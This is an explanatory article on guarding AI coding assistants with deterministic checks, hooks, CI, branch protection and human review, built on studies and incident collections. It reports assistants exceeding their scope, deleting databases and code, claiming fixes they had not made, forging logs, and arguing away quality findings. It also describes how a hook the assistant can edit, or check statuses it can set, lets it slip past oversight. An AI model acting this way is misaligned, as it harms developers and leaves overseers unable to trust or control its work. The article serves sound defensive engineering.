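# Constraining AI coding assistants with automatic checks, plan validation and human review

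## What can go wrong when an AI assistant edits a codebase?

An AI coding assistant, also called a coding agent, is a language model combined with software that lets it read a project's files, run commands and edit code. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the assistant works in a loop where it reads some files, takes a step, looks at the result and chooses the next step. The software around the model is called the harness. According to *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026), a harness needs four parts: the loop itself, tools for acting on files and other systems, a way to manage the model's context (the text it has available at each step), and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions.

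To limit the damage an AI assistant can do, teams run deterministic checks, which are programs such as compilers and style checkers that always give the same result for the same input. They also turn project rules into policy constraints, which software can enforce. They validate the assistant's plan before work starts, and they have people review the finished change and record who approved it. Each of these guards compares the change with a test, a rule, a stated plan or a reviewer's understanding of the code. Their main limit is therefore that if the assistant has misread what the code is for, its plan, code, tests and description can all repeat the mistake, and the change can pass every guard and still be wrong.

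### One change from request to deployment

Suppose a small online shop prints the month first in its invoice dates, and a German customer complains. A developer asks an assistant to print the day first on invoices sent to European addresses.

The shop keeps its code in a repository, which holds every project file and the history of changes. Each entry in that history is a commit, a saved set of edits with an author, a time and a short message. Unfinished work goes on a branch, a separate line of commits. According to *Proposing changes to your work with pull requests*, a guide from the repository hosting service GitHub, a branch isolates development work from everything else in the repository. The invoice change therefore starts on its own branch, and it can be stopped at seven points before customers see it.

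1. Instruction. The assistant starts from the developer's request and from any instruction file in the repository, a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that tells assistants how to work there. The shop's file might forbid edits to the module that calculates tax. A sentence like that stops an edit only if the model follows it.
2. Plan. Many assistants can write out their steps before taking any. Here the plan might be to change the date function and add a test with a German address. The developer, or a program, can compare the plan with the declared scope, which is the list of files and actions that the task may touch, and reject it.
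3. Tool call. To read a file, edit one or run a command, the model sends the harness a structured request, a tool call, which the harness can carry out or refuse. Teams add hooks here: scripts that run automatically before or after an action and can block it. In 8th Light's *Teaching the Agent Our Craft*, a consultancy's account of its own practice, hooks keep an assistant that writes tests from touching anything except test files.
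4. Commit. When the assistant saves its edits as a commit, another hook can scan them for passwords or badly formatted code and refuse them. Git, the program that records the history, lets whoever makes the commit skip this hook with a single option.
5. Continuous integration. The assistant uploads its branch and opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the main code. The page for the proposal, as GitHub's *Pull requests* sets out, gathers a description, the commits, the results of automatic checks and the diff, which shows the exact lines that the change adds, removes or alters. A continuous integration (CI) service builds the program and runs the project's tests, outside the assistant's session.
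6. Review. A person reads the diff, perhaps a dozen lines in this case, and approves it or asks for changes.
7. Merge. The merge gate is the set of conditions that the platform enforces before a pull request may join a protected branch. Under the rules in GitHub's *Managing protected branches*, a project can block any pull request that fails its checks or lacks a set number of approvals.

The merge gate has to be configured carefully. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required check is met if its status is successful, neutral or skipped, so a check that never ran can let a change through. The page also describes an option to discard approvals when new commits arrive. Without it, an approval could cover lines the reviewer never saw.

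After the merge, the shop deploys the new version to its servers, and the next German invoice carries the new date. Commands that the assistant ran along the way took effect earlier, at the tool call. If one of them deleted a database table, nothing later in the list could have stopped the deletion.

### Four kinds of harm

Faulty code does the requested job badly. The assistant might print the day first for American customers too, or break the invoice page. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examines complaints that users of coding tools filed on GitHub. In one, an assistant added a storage library to a production service without checking that the service's environment supported it. The service crashed, and the developer had to do an emergency rollback. In another, an assistant presented code as ready for production although it contained 16 serious SQL injection vulnerabilities,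 which let attackers run database commands by putting them in ordinary input.

Changes outside the task are edits or actions that nobody requested. While changing the date, the assistant might also reorganise the whole invoice module. The result may work, but the reviewer now has hundreds of lines to read instead of a dozen. How often this happens depends heavily on how clearly the request states its limits. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, cite a pilot by Qu and colleagues with 76 paired scenarios, in which Claude Code ran with the model GLM-4.6. When the prompt closed with a list of what the assistant could and couldn't do, it never overstepped, but without that list it did so in 17.1% of runs. Qu and colleagues caution that a test which spells out the boundary measures whether the assistant matches that text, not whether it can work out a boundary for itself.

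An AI assistant can break project rules even when it stays within its task and its code works. For example, a team may require a person's approval before anyone adds an outside library, and the assistant may add one without approval that formats dates correctly. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a user who told an assistant to add new code without modifying any existing code. The assistant changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start.

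Destructive actions delete, overwrite, expose or spend something that the team cannot easily get back. Al Hasan and Biswas quote an account of an eight-hour session in which an assistant deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines of replacements that did not work. Another assistant set up a database that cost $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data, and the developer noticed six months later, when a bill for about $2,400 arrived. In what is probably the best-known case, an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze.

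A single incident can combine several of these harms. The user whose service crashed because of the storage library had also told the assistant not to modify anything, and the assistant claimed to have undone its edit to the configuration file when it had not. Such false reports make every other harm harder to find, because the developer stops looking.

The kind of harm determines where a team can still stop it. Tests in CI can catch faulty code. A program that compares the diff with the declared scope can catch edits outside the task, and a script can enforce rules about outside libraries. The last chance to stop a destructive command is at the tool call, because the command has already run by the time a merge gate checks the changes.

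### Three modes of enforcement

An assistant can get past a guard placed at any of the seven points. In *Introducing Consort*, Hartman (2026) sorts guards by whether the assistant can ignore them. Consort is a framework from the software company Databricks that makes assistants write specifications and tests before code, and Hartman compares it with four other frameworks.

Enforcement by persuasion means instructing the model to follow a rule. Hartman's example is superpowers, a set of prompts that tells the model to write tests first, without exception. Forceful instructions generally improve the model's behaviour, but they cannot rule out violations, because compliance is left to the model, which can also edit the tests.

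One way to constrain an AI coding assistant is to put the effort into a strong specification and plan, then trust the assistant to write the code. GitHub's Spec Kit, for example, runs checklists on the specification, but once coding begins, tests are optional and no program checks that the code follows the plan.

Consort belongs to the remaining mode, enforcement through controls that the assistant cannot edit. A fixed program, not a model, decides which step comes next, and a person must approve each decision before work advances. The tests stay locked within a unit of work, and a pass counts only when the test runner confirms it against a branched copy of a real database. The assistant may write any code within those limits.

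Which of these modes applies at each of the seven control points can depend on what the assistant has permission to edit. An instruction file counts as persuasion wherever it is used. A CI check or a hook on tool calls counts as a control outside the assistant's reach only if the assistant cannot edit it. If the hook is a script in the repository and the assistant can write to that folder, the hook is also only persuasion, because the assistant can change it.

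Abdo and Brom use the same three modes to examine their own workflow for Claude Code, which relies almost entirely on persuasion. One rule required the coordinating agent to compare the project folder with the declared list of files after each block of tasks, and to stop if anything else had changed. Over nine pieces of work, the agent recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks and stopped in four. Most of the undeclared changes were innocent, caused by file-synchronising software or by requests that Abdo and Brom had made midway, but the rule still required the agent to stop. Abdo and Brom also cite a study by Dhruv and colleagues of paired agents working in a loop. When only the prompt set the limit of 30 rounds, one loop reached 67.

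This is suggestive evidence that persuasion sometimes fails, but it comes from small studies, and Abdo and Brom had no comparison group. It also does not show that firmer control produces better software. Hartman, who built Consort and wrote the comparison that favors it, presents that claim as a hypothesis and describes an experiment to test it.

### What collections of incidents show

Three collections published in 2026 show how these harms happen in practice. All of them start from reported problems or demonstrated weaknesses, so they can show what goes wrong and how badly, but not how often, because nobody counted the sessions that ended well.

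Al Hasan and Biswas compiled the collection closest to everyday programming. They gathered 16,586 issues, the public tickets in which users report problems, from the GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human annotators confirmed 547 as safety failures during ordinary use. The annotators graded 150 critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm, and 176 high, meaning severe harm that took extensive manual work to repair, together just under 60% of the failures. The assistant broke instructions or constraints in 221 incidents, performed destructive operations in 134 and bypassed permissions in 100, with some incidents counted under more than one label. In 86 it claimed an action or investigation without evidence of having carried it out, and in 53 it forged evidence such as a log. Over 65% of the incidents happened during bug fixing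 or system setup and configuration.

The 60% figure may not represent ordinary use. It comes from issue trackers, which Al Hasan and Biswas note lean towards visible, severe failures; people rarely file a ticket about a clumsy variable name. The tickets also run only to January 2026, so they are weak evidence about the newest models. Failures in ordinary sessions look milder. Hartman cites a study of tens of thousands of coding sessions in which assistants broke constraints, overreached and misreported, but most such episodes wasted effort and reduced trust without causing irreversible damage.

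*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) covers AI agents of every sort, including some physical machines. Its 487 records describe events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. Someone suffered actual harm in 184 of them, or 38%. That share is almost no guide to risk, because it depends on which kinds of report the registry contains. Actual harm occurred in 87 of the 92 records of failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 that came from researchers' demonstrations and the disclosure of vulnerabilities. The share also depends on which websites supplied the records. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, 24% involved actual harm, but this rose to 40% when Kumar and colleagues removed the ten websites that supplied the most records.

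The registry is even less useful for judging how well controls work. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on how any control performed, and controls that work rarely make the news. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) investigated the causes of security incidents involving AI agents. Their system, ROGUE-AI, used language models to find and label public reports, which yielded 199 incidents in which an agent's own action had caused harm or served an attacker. Coding agents made up the largest group with 67 incidents, followed by evaluations by AI vendors with 30 and the supply chain of add-on tools with 28. Enterprise agents and browser agents had 17 each, and the remaining 40 were spread across five smaller categories.

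| Root cause | What it covers | All 199 incidents | 67 with coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | The agent followed text from an untrusted source, such as a web page | 82 | 27 |
| Unchecked authority | A high-impact action went ahead without a confirmation or limit | 27 | 6 |
| Goal overreach | The agent left its scope | 27 | 1 |
| Wrong target | The agent acted on the wrong environment, path, recipient or amount | 25 | 21 |
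| Untrusted component | A tool or package was malicious or changed after approval | 21 | 4 |
| Instruction disregard | The agent broke an explicit rule from its user | 8 | 6 |
| Fabrication | The agent stated false facts on which someone relied | 6 | 0 |
| Failure escalation | Recovery from an error grew into the harm | 2 | 2 |
| Manipulation | Someone talked the agent into it | 1 | 0 |

The top row is misleading about daily work. It consists mostly of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, and most of those cases are demonstrations by researchers. Of the 72 incidents that caused real-world harm, 62 had no attacker and 2 were prompt injections. The most common result was data loss, in 32 of the 72. Coding agents accounted for 21 of the 25 incidents in the whole collection where an agent acted on the wrong target. The finer categories are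 less certain, because another model that relabelled the 72 incidents chose the same root cause in 55. Wang and colleagues add that public reports over-represent incidents that people like to write about.

They also rebuilt 96 of the catalogued incidents offline, in 108 versions. Nearly all versions had a matched control, a copy of the situation without the suspected hazard. Five models from four companies caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard present, and in at most 1% of the controls. These percentages apply to rebuilt accidents, not to normal use. The situation mattered more than the choice of model, since differences between the rebuilt situations explained 75% of the variation in harm and differences between the models explained 2%.

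Wang and colleagues also tested remedies in the situations where each model had failed most often, with harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. Repeating the rule in the user's message lowered the rate only to 67% to 80%. Following each tool output with a note that named the hazard and its consequence cut harm to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the rate was still as high as 62% for the other models. In many of the harmful sessions, then, the model lacked a fact about its surroundings, such as that the tests would wipe the production database.

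Controls outside the model worked even better, if they checked the right thing. In one reconstructed incident, an add-on tool changed its description after the user had approved the tool. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the system recognised approved tools by name, but in none of 16 when it compared a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the description, at every call.

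## What can a deterministic check establish?

A deterministic check is a function that takes a diff, a file tree (all the project's files at one commit) or a trajectory (the full record of the assistant's steps during a task) and returns pass, fail or not applicable. The input limits what the check can establish. A check that reads only the diff can establish whether the assistant edited the tax module. Checking whether the edit breaks the invoice page requires the file tree, because the page's code may be in a file the assistant didn't change. Checking whether the assistant ran a command against the live database requires the trajectory, because such a command may not change any project files.

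Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define checks in this way for customer-service agents. Each gate takes the name of the tool the agent wants to use, the arguments and the current contents of the database, and returns allow or reject. A gate writes nothing and calls no model. They tested four gates on simulated airline bookings, where the tools carried out any well-formed request even if the airline's policy forbade it. With the gates, GPT-4o mini, a small older model, completed 42.0% of tasks correctly, up from 29.6%. Gates added little in a retail simulation whose tools already refused forbidden requests.

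Almost all of the gain came from one gate, which blocked forbidden cancellations and was correct all 161 times it fired. Only 5% of another gate's rejections were correct. Both gates were fully deterministic, so determinism doesn't guarantee accuracy, and a team has to measure a check's accuracy separately.

A deterministic check is guaranteed to give the same result only if all of its inputs are the same. A dependency audit compares package versions with a database of known vulnerabilities, and that database grows daily, so a commit that passes on Monday can fail on Tuesday. A test that reads the clock or calls a website has the same problem. Claude Code also supports hooks that use a model to evaluate a condition. Anthropic recommends them for decisions that require judgement, but they don't meet the definition of a deterministic check.

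When a check is "not applicable", such as a migration test on a diff without a migration, the platform must decide whether the merge can go ahead. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, a job that a condition skips reports "Success", but if a path filter skips a whole workflow, its checks stay pending and block the merge. A job that depends on a failed job may not block the merge either. If a project requires only a security scan, and the scan waits for the build, a broken build could therefore let the change through unscanned. CircleCI, another CI service, had planned to report skipped jobs as successes, but announced in *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* that it would not report them at all, so that required checks must run and pass.

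A check can also crash. Reddy and colleagues let the tool call go ahead when this happens, so that a bug in the check doesn't block legitimate work. A team guarding a production database would probably want the call blocked.

### What each kind of check proves

Formatting and lint rules examine the text of the code without running it. A formatter proves that the layout follows a convention. A linter looks for patterns that often cause trouble, and teams can add their own rules, written by hand or derived from project documents. GitLab's *AI-Assisted Development Playbook*, a guide for the company's developers, gives the example of a rule that blocks empty error handlers. Another example is a test that fails if the code for storing data imports from the code that handles web requests. A pass proves that the pattern is absent, but the code may still hide errors in a way that no rule covers.

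A type checker proves that each operation receives the kind of value it expects, for instance that a date function never receives text. It covers every path through the code it analyses, including paths that no test runs. In languages such as Python, where types are optional, the guarantee weakens wherever the programmer left them out. A type checker also cannot tell apart two values of the same type, such as an order date and a delivery date.

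Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. A pass proves that the code gave those results for those inputs, and it means less if the assistant could edit the tests. GitLab recommends two kinds of test for work with assistants. Characterization tests record what existing code does before someone reorganises it, and golden fixture tests compare new output with stored output. Both detect changes in behaviour, so they also preserve any bug in the recorded behaviour.

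Static security analysis searches code for dangerous constructions, such as those that allow SQL injection. A pass means the tool found none of the problems it models. The tool usually cannot detect that a page wrongly shows one customer's invoices to another, because whether this is a flaw depends on who is supposed to see them.

Secret scanners such as gitleaks look for text that resembles a password or an access key. They work well for keys with a recognisable format and badly for passwords that look like ordinary words.

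Dependency rules concern outside packages. Language models sometimes suggest packages that do not exist, and attackers register malicious packages under those names. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, recommends verifying that a package exists, blocking packages below a minimum age, keeping a list of approved packages and rejecting versions with known vulnerabilities. It treats a package created less than 30 days ago as suspicious. A related check flags unexpected changes to the lock file, which records the exact version of every package. These checks establish facts about a package's history, but not whether its code is safe or whether the project needs it.

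A protected path is a file or folder that the assistant may not edit. Anthropic publishes a short example script for Claude Code that blocks an edit if the file's path contains `.env`, `package-lock.json` or `.git/`. The script is simple, so its mistakes are easy to predict. It would block `.env.example`, which is usually a harmless template. It would also miss a shell command that overwrites a protected file, because it checks only the tool call's path field, and a shell request has no separate path field.

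Database migrations are scripts that change the structure of a database, for example by adding a column. A migration test runs them on a scratch database and inspects the result. It should start once from an empty database and once from a copy of the production structure, because the results can differ. Migration tools record which scripts have run and skip them the next time, so if an assistant edits an old migration, the edit takes effect on an empty database but never reaches production. Neither test shows how long a migration would lock a table with ten million rows, unless the copy includes a table that large.

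GitLab's playbook includes a sample instruction file that tells assistants not to change migrations unless someone explicitly asks. The playbook also warns that a rule does not exist if the agent can break it and still pass the pipeline. By that standard, the migration rule also needs a check in CI.

Machine-checked proofs give the strongest guarantee. Someone writes a formal specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the code must do, and a program called a proof checker verifies every step of a proof that the code meets it. The proof covers all inputs that the specification allows, and the guarantee is the same whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with its proof and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program.

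Proofs can also cover the rules that constrain an agent. *Tether* (2026) presents a system in which a user names a set of rules, a starting state and a bad state. A language model then tries to write a proof that the bad state is unreachable, or to find a sequence of steps that leads to it. This might help with policies like the paper's benchmark. That policy has 24 rules plus numerous exceptions, and the part that protects secret data has 7 rules of its own. It can be easier to state that secret data must never reach the agent's context than to confirm, by reading all the rules together, that they prevent it.

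However, a proof only establishes that a program meets its formal specification, which may not fully capture the intended rule. Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file. The specification captures this rule only if its definition of "send" includes every way the program can send a message, and some of those ways may be hard to find. If the definition omits one, the proof still succeeds, but the program can still send messages that way after reading a file. The script that overlooks shell commands has a simpler version of the same gap.

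### Why an analyser must sometimes be wrong

Some limits on checking are mathematical, so better tools cannot remove them. Henry Gordon Rice proved one such limit, now called Rice's theorem, in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. If some programs have a given property in how they behave when run and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

The invoice dates from the online shop show why. Suppose an analyser could always tell whether an invoice program will ever print the month first. For any other program P, we could write an invoice program that runs P, discards its output, and then prints a date with the month first. This invoice program prints the month first if and only if P finishes. The analyser could therefore solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm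 can do this.

No analyser of program behaviour can always give an answer, catch every fault and avoid every false alarm, so designers have to give up one of the three. Type checkers mostly accept false alarms, and so reject some programs that would have run correctly. Many security scanners are designed to miss some faults, because developers stop reading the output of a tool that gives too many warnings.

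Guarantees are still possible despite the theorem. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2024) explains that an analysis with the right approximations can cover all possible executions of a program. Tests usually cannot. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and running them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. A test suite covers a tiny sample of those inputs, and its value depends on who chose the sample.

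Rice's theorem also does not apply to questions about a program's text. A few lines of code can determine exactly whether a diff changes a file in the migrations folder. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) shows that a tool can enforce a rule by accepting or rejecting programs before they run if and only if the rule is decidable. Teams can often replace a rule about behaviour with a stricter rule about text. For example, no tool can decide in general whether code will ever delete a customer record, but a linter can forbid the delete command everywhere except in one folder. The stricter rule also forbids some harmless code.

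Hamlen and colleagues distinguish two reasons a mechanism may fail to enforce a rule. It may lack the computing power to reach the right answer from the information it has, in which case another mechanism might succeed. Or it may be unable to observe the events that matter, in which case every mechanism with the same information fails.

### What a check can require

A hook on tool calls is also limited because it must return its verdict before the run has finished. Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this never happens". More exactly, a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it reaches a point after which no continuation could repair the violation. For example, if the rule is never to delete the production database, a run that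 deletes it has broken the rule whatever it does next.

A monitor that checks only the steps so far cannot reliably enforce the rule that an assistant must run the tests after editing code. When the assistant has edited a file but not run the tests, it has broken the rule so far, but it could still comply by running them next. If the monitor stops the assistant at that point, it may end a session that would have been fine. If it lets the assistant continue, the assistant may finish the session without running the tests.

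In Schneider's example from online commerce, once a customer has paid, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing the service. It cannot guarantee that the seller provides it, because the seller can stop acting altogether.

Monitors cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider considers the rule that nobody may wait longer than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can detect a violation of this rule but cannot prevent it, because it cannot stop time from passing. Basin et al. (2012) refine the theory by separating actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe.

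Monitors that can delay actions can enforce more rules than those that can't. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) analyses monitors that hold actions back until the whole sequence satisfies the rule, much as a database handles a transaction. Such a monitor can enforce the rule that any run which does something must eventually perform an audit, because the held actions don't take effect until the audit happens. If every run ends, the monitor can enforce any rule that a program can decide, provided that doing nothing obeys the rule.

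A merge gate can require that the tests ran and that a person approved, because the platform holds the assistant's edits on a branch until those conditions are met. When the gate checks them, the part of the run it covers is finished and recorded in a final diff, a list of check results and a list of approvals, so a program can look up whether each condition was met. A monitor that can only watch a run and halt it cannot require that something was done.

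Another way to get the same result is to rewrite the requirement as a safety property of the merge: no change may join the main code before its tests have passed. *VIGIL* (2026), which describes a run-time monitor for AI agents, formalises obligations this way, as steps that must come before an artifact is released. The gate still cannot make anybody do the work, so a pull request that nobody reviews stays open indefinitely.

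Holding an action back also works only if the action can wait. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the analysis to AI agents with tools. A monitor that can hold a payment until its confirmation arrives can enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation, but a gate that must allow or block each irreversible action immediately cannot. A merge gate can therefore hold back a coding assistant's edits but not the commands the assistant runs.

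Ray's guarantees for deterministic gates also assume that the gate can evaluate the rule's conditions without error. A gate can add up the day's payments and compare them with a limit. But checking an email for personal data requires interpreting the text, and a classifier that does this will sometimes be wrong. Blocking one action also doesn't determine what the agent does next. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that run-time monitors give guarantees for only one step or a few steps ahead, and describes agents that found another unsafe route after a monitor blocked the direct one.

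### Where to run the check

Teams often run the same check in several places. Richardson (2026), in *GenAI-based development platform*, describes four layers around Claude Code in his own projects. The first is a checklist of tools for the assistant to run before each commit, including a linter, a type checker and CodeScene, which scores how easy code is to maintain. Every modified file must score 10 in CodeScene. Claude Code often argued that it could ignore the problems CodeScene found, for instance because they were "pre-existing".

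Richardson therefore repeated most of the checklist in a commit hook and added a secret scanner. A CI service reruns the tests and some of the other checks after each upload, and CodeScene scores the pull request. The CodeScene review now rarely fails, because the commit hook catches problems earlier. Only the search for unused code is left to the assistant alone, because its results need interpretation. This is one developer's experience, without measurements, but it illustrates which checks suit the commit hook, the services that run after upload, and the assistant.

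| Place | Speed | Who can switch it off | What it has to work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in the editor or harness | Must finish in moments, because it runs before each action | Anyone who can edit its settings, sometimes including the assistant | One proposed action and the files on disk |
| Commit hook | Usually seconds | Whoever makes the commit | The files about to enter the commit |
| CI | Often minutes | Anyone who can change the CI configuration | The whole file tree on a separate machine |
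| Branch protection | Immediate, once the results are in | Repository administrators | Check results and approvals |

In an example from Anthropic, a hook denies a tool call that contains `rm -rf`, a command that deletes whole folders. If the hook reports nothing, the call still goes through Claude Code's normal permission process. According to Armadillo, a third-party documentation site, administrators can also set hooks that users and projects cannot disable, which would prevent the assistant from disabling them too.

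The commit hook is a good place to scan for secrets because it runs while the commit is still on the developer's machine, whereas a scan in CI finds them only after someone has uploaded them. According to the Git manual, the pre-commit hook runs before Git obtains the commit message, so this hook cannot check claims made in the message.

CI can run slower checks, but it can still miss a conflict between two changes that each pass alone. To catch such conflicts, GitHub offers a strict setting, which requires a branch to include the latest code from main before it can merge, and a merge queue, which tests each change together with those ahead of it.

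Branch protection relies on results that other systems report and does not examine the code itself. By default, its rules do not apply to administrators, and any person or program with write access can set the result of any check. An assistant with write access could therefore mark the checks on its own code as passed, unless the project accepts those results only from a particular app.

### One diff and its verdicts

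Suppose the online shop also has wholesale customers in Germany, who currently have 14 days to pay. A developer asks the assistant to give these customers ten working days instead, and to store the due date so that the reminder emails can use it. The assistant adds `workcal`, a library invented for this example, which counts working days and skips public holidays. The extract below leaves out the lock file and the line that saves the date.

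```diff
 requirements.txt
+workcal==3.2.0

 migrations/0042_invoice_fields.sql
 ALTER TABLE invoices ADD COLUMN vat_number TEXT;
+ALTER TABLE invoices ADD COLUMN due_on DATE;

 billing/wholesale.py
 from datetime import timedelta
+from workcal import add_workdays

 def payment_due(order):
-    return order.invoiced_on + timedelta(days=14)
+    return add_workdays(order.invoiced_on, 10, "DE")

 tests/test_wholesale.py
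+def test_ten_working_days():
+    order = Order(invoiced_on=date(2027, 5, 10))
+    assert payment_due(order) == date(2027, 5, 25)
```

The test is better than it looks because the assistant chose a period that includes Whit Monday, a public holiday in Germany. Without a holiday, ten working days from a weekday come to 14 calendar days, so the old code would also pass on most dates. For this period, it would give 24 May and fail.

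| Check | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lint | Fail, then pass | The `timedelta` import is now unused, and the assistant deletes it |
| Types | Pass | `add_workdays` receives a date and returns a date |
| Tests | Pass | The new test and all the old ones give the expected results |
| Security analysis | Pass | No visitor's input reaches a database command |
| Secret scan | Pass | Nothing in the diff resembles a key |
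| Dependency rules | Pass | `workcal` is six years old, has no known vulnerabilities and matches the lock file |
| Protected paths | Fail, then pass | The diff edits a migration, and the person responsible for the database approves it |
| Migration test | Pass | Migration 0042 has not yet run in production, so the new column appears from both starting points |
| Proof | Not applicable | The billing code has no formal specification |

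The change is still wrong. The shop's new contract gives customers ten working days from delivery to pay, but the code counts from the invoice date. The developer did not mention the new term in the request, and the contract is in the sales team's files, outside the repository. The old function counted from the invoice date, so the assistant did the same. A customer whose goods arrive eight working days after the invoice now has two working days to pay before the reminders start.

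The type checker accepts the invoice date because it has the same type as the correct date. The test passes because the assistant based it on the same interpretation of the request as the code. If the assistant had also written a formal specification, it would probably have used the invoice date there too, and the proof would have succeeded.

This failure is the other kind that Hamlen and colleagues describe, in which the mechanism lacks the information it needs, and is unrelated to Rice's theorem. One more test, with an order delivered a week after its invoice, would have caught the fault, but only someone who knew the contract's terms could have written that test.

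## How do a project's written rules become enforced constraints?

Software projects usually state their rules in prose. Contribution guides explain to newcomers how to format a commit message and which tests to add, and instruction files give AI assistants similar rules. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files, found that 98.2% of projects had at least one rule in their instructions. In an average project, 52.6% of the statements were rules, 29.8% described the code, and 17.6% gave commands or pointed to other material. Most rules concerned code conventions, building the program and the assistant's workflow. A few address a known problem with assistants, which sometimes weaken a test to make it pass. Among files with rules on writing tests, 4.9% forbid this.

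A written rule becomes a policy constraint when a program can check whether a change obeys it, and a hook, CI service or merge gate acts on the result. Until then, compliance depends on the assistant finding the rule and following it.

### How often assistants break rules left as text

Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, measured how often assistants follow a project's written rules. Their benchmark, SWE-CC, extends 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The original tasks ask only for a fix that passes the project's tests. SWE-CC also asks the assistant to commit the fix and write the pull request text. It records the whole trajectory and grades it against the project's own rules with a set of 823 checkers, all short deterministic programs. Four models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash,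 DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5) attempted every task in two harnesses and under two conditions, for 8,000 runs in total.

In the first condition, the prompt included a link to the project's documentation and an instruction to read the rules there before starting. The assistants solved 75% to 94% of the tasks, depending on the model and harness, but broke 43.1% of the applicable rules that the checkers could grade. Runs that solved their task still broke 7.7 rules on average. One assistant's fix to Django, a web framework, passed every test but checked a true-or-false result with `assertTrue`, where Django's guide requires `assertIs`.

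That fault is minor, and the 43.1% combines rules of very different importance. The assistants broke about 16% of the rules on language style, which resemble conventions that models learn in training. They broke about 82% of the rules on AI-assisted contributions, which include duties to disclose the use of AI. The published counts imply that this group accounted for nearly two-fifths of all violations, and that the assistants broke about 33% of the other rules. Eighteen of the checkers also require something only a human contributor can supply, such as a statement that a person has read and understood the change.

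In solved tasks, 50.3% of the violations came from the trajectory, meaning how the assistant did the work. For example, a project may require contributors to run the tests before committing, and the finished code looks the same whether or not they did. Dang and colleagues also include in this group rules about disclosing how the work was done, so the 50.3% covers more than skipped steps.

The assistants tried to open the documentation containing the rules in only 28.9% of runs, although they were instructed to. They obtained any rule text in only 12.6% of runs, partly because the harnesses cut long output short. In OpenHands, one of the two harnesses, the share of runs with an attempt ranged from 2.8% with Gemini 3.7 Flash to 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

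In the second condition, Dang and colleagues put all the rules into one local file and told the assistants to read it. The assistants opened the file in 91.6% of runs, and average compliance rose by 8.75 percentage points, with almost no change in the number of tasks solved. Compliance rose from about 62% to 89% for rules about commits, but only from 18% to 29% for rules on AI-assisted contributions. The best combination of model and harness still broke nearly 29% of the applicable rules. Giving assistants the rules in one file and telling them to read it would therefore prevent many violations without enforcement, but many others would remain.

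*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant follows rules that the developer states in the request itself, so it doesn't have to find them. A request might tell the assistant to edit only one folder and to reproduce the bug before fixing it. The benchmark has 358 tasks with 2,836 such constraints, about eight per task. The best of 19 model and harness combinations, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline harness, met 70.1% of individual constraints but met every scored item in only 19.0% of tasks. Failures were most common in the order of work, tool use and the final report.

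Five engineers reviewed the constraints from 50 tasks and judged 94% of them feasible, so infeasible constraints probably explain little of this. A language model judged some of the results, so the scores are less certain than SWE-CC's in that respect.

Limits on scope seem easier to convey in text. In the pilot described earlier, from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code never overstepped when the request stated its scope. The full benchmark, Overeager-Bench, has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four products and six models. Removing the statement of scope raised the rate of overstepping by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every model that the researchers compared across products. In one scenario without a clear limit, a user asked Claude Code to tidy a folder, and it deleted all five files, including the only copy of the production credentials.

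The harness mattered more than the wording. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, while Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7%. But that ranking may not hold elsewhere. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 10,000 harmless requests through four harnesses and five models, and assistants went out of scope in 19.51% of them. The rate was lowest for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex, at 4.80%, and highest for OpenHands with GLM-5, at 57.20%.

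The 19.51% and 57.20% figures are not everyday rates, because SNARE gives more runs to scenarios that have already caused trouble and adds text that nudges the assistant towards overstepping. It also counts any file the assistant adds or deletes without a request as overstepping. Differences between harnesses explained 56% of the variation in SNARE's results and differences between models explained 21%, so a team cannot judge from the model alone whether an assistant will stay within scope.

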